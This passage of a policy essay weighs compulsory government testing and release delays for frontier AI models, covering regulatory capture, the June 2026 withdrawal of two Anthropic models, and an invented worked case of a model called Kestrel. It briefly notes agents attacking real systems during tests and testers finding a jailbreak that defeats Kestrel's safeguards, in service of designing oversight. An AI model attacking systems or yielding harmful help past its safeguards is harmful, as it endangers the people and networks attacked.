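Amodei's sincerity is not a sufficient answer to Sacks's charge. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and waits briefly before release, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a competitor that does neither. Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than small ones can.

The terms of a bill are better evidence of regulatory capture than its proposer's motives. Anthropic's June framework covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and uses revenue and spending thresholds aimed at very large developers, so it would not cover a start-up building a tutoring app. A small company with an unusually dangerous model would be harder to exempt, and a fee that rises with revenue would help it more than an exemption would.

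The cool response from other companies is some evidence that the whole industry doesn't want these rules, but they might still suit Anthropic. The voluntary system favours large companies too, since the White House mostly left small developers out of its preview of the secret review framework. If the rules were in a published law, everyone could at least read them.

Makers of open-weight models have the most reason to complain. A company that runs its own service can add a filter and launch two weeks later, but they have no similar fix once the weights are published.

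### Political use of the power

The events of June 2026 show how a government can act when no rules limit its power over releases. On 10 June Anthropic called for a power to block dangerous models. Two days later the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without giving specific details of its concern.

Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among officials, business leaders and Sacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Two months earlier the White House had removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI, reportedly in part because it was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. This does not prove that officials withdrew the models to punish Anthropic, but a decision made honestly on safety grounds would have been hard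 to distinguish from punishment.

This is the most serious objection to a veto, but it is also a reason to legislate, because the government has already used such a power. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. A statute could require evidence, written reasons and an appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. It would help only if it also stopped officials from using export controls to bypass the new process, as an administration in a hurry would otherwise do.

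### Risks before release

A veto over release may come too late, because a model can cause harm before it is released. AISI's and Anthropic's agents attacked real systems during tests, and companies now use unreleased models to build the next ones. Someone could also steal a model's weights before the public knew the model existed.

This evidence counts against making release the only trigger, but not against compulsion. Amodei's outline would start the duties when training or internal use begins. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, likewise defines pacing by when developers build AI above a given capability level. But checking internal use requires inspectors who can see a company's research, which is far more intrusive than providing an early copy of a product. Reporting duties and embedded evaluators seem a better way to begin than a power to stop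 training runs, because no agency yet has a tested method for deciding which runs to stop.

The case for compulsory access is good, and the case for a short delay based on demonstrated danger is reasonable. The case for requiring government approval for every model before release is much weaker, mainly because nobody can yet test models well enough to justify approving them.

### Six choices applied to one model

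Suppose an American company has trained a model called Kestrel and wants to launch it as a service on 1 March. The model, dates and results are invented.

Kestrel took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so a review threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would not cover it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks this measure is useful for research but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on it. One is that it doesn't reflect later training, so two versions of Kestrel could have the same loss and very different hacking skills.

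A better trigger would be the model's score on an agreed set of tasks. This would depend on the company running the tasks honestly, so the law would need penalties for false reports. Kestrel reaches the threshold in December, when only the company's staff are using it. Officials learn this in December if the duty begins with internal use, but they first see the model at the end of January if it begins with a planned release.

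The review lasts 30 days, counted from 30 January, when the testers have a working version without safeguards. If the period began with the company's first email, a slow set-up could use up half of it. The law also has to settle what happens if the testers run out of time. Here Kestrel may launch unless officials extend the review, which they can do once, with written reasons. This prevents an understaffed agency from blocking models by neglect, but some models will launch with too little testing.

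Officials may delay a model if it takes over a defended test network in more than 20 per cent of attempts and does much better than any model already available. By 18 February, the model being tested, Kestrel, has succeeded in four of ten attempts. This isn't enough to justify a delay, because its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. After 40 more attempts, it has succeeded in 18 of 50, and the range is about 23 to 51 per cent, which is entirely above the threshold. The best public model succeeds in two of 50. The testers also find a jailbreak that gets the same help from the version of Kestrel with safeguards.

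The testers report these results on 26 February to an official who did not run the tests and whom the president cannot dismiss without cause. The NSA can give evidence but doesn't decide whether to delay the launch, since it may want the model for itself. The next day, the official delays the launch until the jailbreak stops working, for up to 30 days. If the law had only required the company to give testers access, the company would have had the same findings and could still have launched on 1 March.

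The company can appeal to judges with security clearances, who must rule within ten days. The judges can see the classified evidence and decide whether it meets the standard, but they don't redo the scientific analysis. The company decides a repair would be quicker than an appeal. It finishes a new filter on 10 March, the testers attack it for five days without success, and Kestrel launches on 16 March, 15 days late.

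On the day it orders a delay, the agency announces the delay, the type of risk and the date the order expires. After the launch, it also publishes the version tested, the number of attempts and the results, but not the jailbreak. Customers can then see that the testers examined hacking but not, for example, biological weapons.

The case would be harder if the company had planned to publish Kestrel's weights. Users could remove the new filter, so the official would have to ban publication or accept that anyone could use the model for attacks. If the present gap held, a ban would keep that ability out of open models for perhaps four to seven months, until another developer released one with the same ability.
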